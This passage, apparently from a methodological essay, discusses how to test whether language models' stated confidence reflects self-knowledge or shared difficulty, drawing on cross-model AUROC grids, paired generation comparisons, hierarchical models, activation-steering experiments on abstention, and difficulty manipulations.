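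The Atlas questions are multiple-choice and T4-CR's are open-ended, so Flash's confidence might still be flat on open-ended questions in general. Asking Flash all 36 questions from T1-CC and T4-CR with each rating scale, in separate conversations, would show whether the questions or the scale caused the difference. Adding a few hundred harder questions would produce enough errors to test the escalation rule.

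### Self-knowledge or shared difficulty

Even if a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, it may only track which questions are hard for any model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes that lowering confidence on difficult-looking questions can improve reliability without reflecting any self-knowledge.

To test for self-knowledge, a researcher can use each model's confidence to predict the correctness of every model's answers. In this invented example, the numbers are AUROCs:

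| | Model A's answers | Model B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's confidence | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Model B's confidence | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Model A's confidence predicts both models' errors better than Model B's confidence does, so A's advantage is mostly in judging difficulty. Across the two models, confidence averages 0.715 at predicting a model's own errors and 0.690 at predicting the other model's errors, so the advantage from self-knowledge is only 0.025. This comparison cancels out differences in how well each model judges and in how predictable its answers are. Resampling the questions gives an uncertainty interval for the self-knowledge advantage in these two models.

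*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a grid of this kind with five models as predictors and five as targets. The models were not consistently better at predicting their own correctness than other models' correctness.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting asked 20 models whether they could answer each question on six benchmarks. They ran a factor analysis that assumes a model says yes when its confidence, which varies continuously, exceeds its own threshold. On SQuAD, a set of factual questions, one factor explained about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. The pattern was less clear in mathematics and coding, where the data violated the assumptions of the analysis.

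They also compared confidence with performance, question by question. On SQuAD, the main confidence factor and the main performance factor correlated at 0.591. Among questions on which the models disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.230. Some of that fall is expected, because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of both measures, which weakens their correlation.

Their pairwise test is more direct. If models have self-knowledge, one that says it can answer a question should be more likely to succeed than one that says it can't. On SQuAD, the average rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was only 0.037. Among pairs with similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except a mathematics one, where reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could.

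Moran and Whiting then asked a representative model the same confidence question 20 times and compared its replies with the consensus of all the models. The consensus predicted the model's success better in six of seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the consensus had an AUROC of 0.750, and the model's own replies had 0.622. These results don't prove that a model's own confidence adds nothing to the consensus, which a regression containing both would test.

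In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found some self-knowledge inside models. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's activity on the same question. Across all questions, both kinds of classifier did about equally well. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so predicting one model's success largely meant predicting the other's.

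On the remaining factual questions, a model's own activity predicted its success better than the other model's activity did, for all three models on all three datasets. The advantage closed about 5% of the gap between the best rival classifier and perfect prediction. Mathematics questions showed no advantage. Selecting questions on which the models differ probably exaggerates the effect, because any information in the other model's activity about its own success is then misleading. But the selection could have this effect only if that activity contained model-specific information.

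The two findings are compatible, since a model may have information about its own errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Training can change what stated confidence reflects. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained models to predict their own accuracy. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked how consistently the model gave the same answer, which can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

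### Comparing generations on the same questions

A newer model can have a higher AUROC because it is better at assigning low confidence to its errors, or only because it no longer makes the confident errors that lowered the older model's score. Cacioli distinguishes these explanations by taking questions that the older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70 and checking how the newer model responds to them.

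| Older → newer model | Questions | Newer model answers correctly | Change in confidence when still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 → 4.5 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 → V3.2 | 160 | 37.5% | −2.0 |

Gemma 4 fixed most of Gemma 3's errors but remained almost as confident in the rest. It also got 32 questions wrong that Gemma 3 had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 90.8. Opus 4.5 fixed fewer of its predecessor's errors but was less confident in those that remained. Cacioli therefore attributes Gemma 4's higher AUROC mainly to fewer errors, and Opus 4.5's to better monitoring.

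Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 7.9 points on the errors that remained and by 7.8 points on those it fixed. A model that lowered all its ratings by about eight points would produce the same figures without any improvement in monitoring. The rise in AUROC makes a uniform shift unlikely, but reporting the change in confidence on questions that both versions got right would show directly whether one occurred.

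Paired comparisons suit small panels because both models answer the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. They are limited by the number of errors, and the −7.9 is based on only about 52 questions.

### Hierarchical models

Analysing each model separately wastes information, because the other models provide a rough idea of what to expect. Pooling all the responses hides differences between models. A hierarchical model is a compromise that estimates an effect for each language model and the spread of those effects at the same time. For confidence and correctness, it could take this form:

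log-odds that model i answers question j correctly = abilityᵢ − difficultyⱼ + slopeᵢ × confidenceᵢⱼ

Confidence is model i's rating on a question minus its average rating, so that a model which always gives high ratings doesn't distort the slope. The difficulty term captures the difficulty shared by all the models, and a positive slope means that confidence predicts a model's errors beyond what shared difficulty predicts. The slopes follow a normal distribution across models with mean β and standard deviation τ. Adding questions makes the estimate of each slope more precise, but improving the estimate of τ requires more models.

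The difficulty term is hard to estimate with few models. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), which compares confidence in English and African languages, uses two outside measures of difficulty. The first, based on the errors of 5,226 leaderboard models, may correct too little because it predicts the tested models' errors less well. The second, based on the errors of the other tested models, may correct too much because those models share many errors. Reporting results with both measures gives a plausible range.

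A simplified version of the hierarchical model for the Probe's T1-CC omits difficulty and uses only the eight rank correlations. On Fisher's scale, their standard deviation is 0.20, slightly less than the 0.22 or so that sampling error alone would produce. The best estimate of τ is therefore zero, and the model pulls all eight correlations to a common value of about 0.41. By this analysis, Flash's first place on T1-CC is not evidence that it monitors itself better than the other models.

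Real differences may still exist, because τ is very uncertain with only eight models. Its 95% interval runs from zero to about 0.33. If τ is at the upper end, the true correlation for a new model could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8. A hierarchical model can thus improve the estimates for the eight language models tested, but it can't compensate for having so few when the claim is about language models in general.

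### Experiments that change confidence

Confidence and abstention could be correlated simply because hard questions lower confidence and make abstention more likely. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues began with a regression that controls for difficulty. Across 1,000 questions, GPT-4o's confidence, based on token probabilities, had an effect on abstention about ten times as large as that of any other predictor. They measured difficulty by GPT-4o's own accuracy over 20 reruns with the options shuffled. This measure is noisy, so the regression may not remove all the influence of difficulty.

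They then changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, with a method called activation steering:

1. They selected 25 questions that the model answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it answered correctly with low confidence.
2. They averaged the model's internal activity for each group and subtracted one average from the other.
3. While the model worked on 500 new questions, they added this difference to its activity, or subtracted it, at several strengths.

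Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The questions were the same each time, so their difficulty can't explain the change. A correlation across models can't rule out that explanation as directly, however many models there are. This is also the kind of evidence needed under Borsboom's causal account of validity, in which changing the attribute changes the score.

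The steering may have changed the model's readiness to commit to an answer more than its belief that the answer was right. The researchers defined high confidence as a large difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. In their mediation analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measure that shift with the same two probabilities. The model abstains when abstaining is more probable than the best answer, so the result is close to true by definition. A better check would be to steer the model when it can't abstain and see whether its stated confidence changes.

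A signal that drives abstention may also be inaccurate. Gemma's internal activity at the point of steering predicted the correctness of its answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, so the experiment is better evidence of control than of good monitoring.

Changing a model's instructions, unlike steering, doesn't require access to its internals. Kumaran and colleagues told four models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100. Abstention rose with the threshold, but not as instructed. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in an earlier phase. The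 agreement among the four therefore applies to models that abstain often enough to study, under prompts that get them to respond to the threshold.

Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models after the researchers controlled for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A benchmark that collects only one of these signals may therefore miss part of what drives a model's decision to abstain.

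### Experiments that change difficulty

Researchers can also change the difficulty of a judgement and check whether the model's confidence changes accordingly. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model judged wrong answers that it hadn't produced. Its average confidence was 0.31 in the most plausible answers, 0.12 in less plausible ones and 0.06 in unrelated ones. A working monitor should produce this ordering, although judging supplied answers may not require self-knowledge.

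*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added misleading details to questions from a graduate economics exam. The models had already rated the difficulty of each original question in a separate conversation. They recognised the hardest questions, but otherwise their ratings barely tracked their success. The added details reduced success most on the questions that models had rated easiest. A model that never solves a hard question can't do worse on it, so the paper repeats the analysis without the questions each model rarely solved.

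The Probe could use the same design. A builder would write an easy and a hard version of each T4-CR question, give each version to the model in a separate conversation, and compare the change in confidence with the change in accuracy. If a model like Flash answers "100" to nearly everything, its accuracy would drop on the hard versions but its confidence would not. A few hundred pairs would establish this for one model, and repeating the test on each further model would be a replication.
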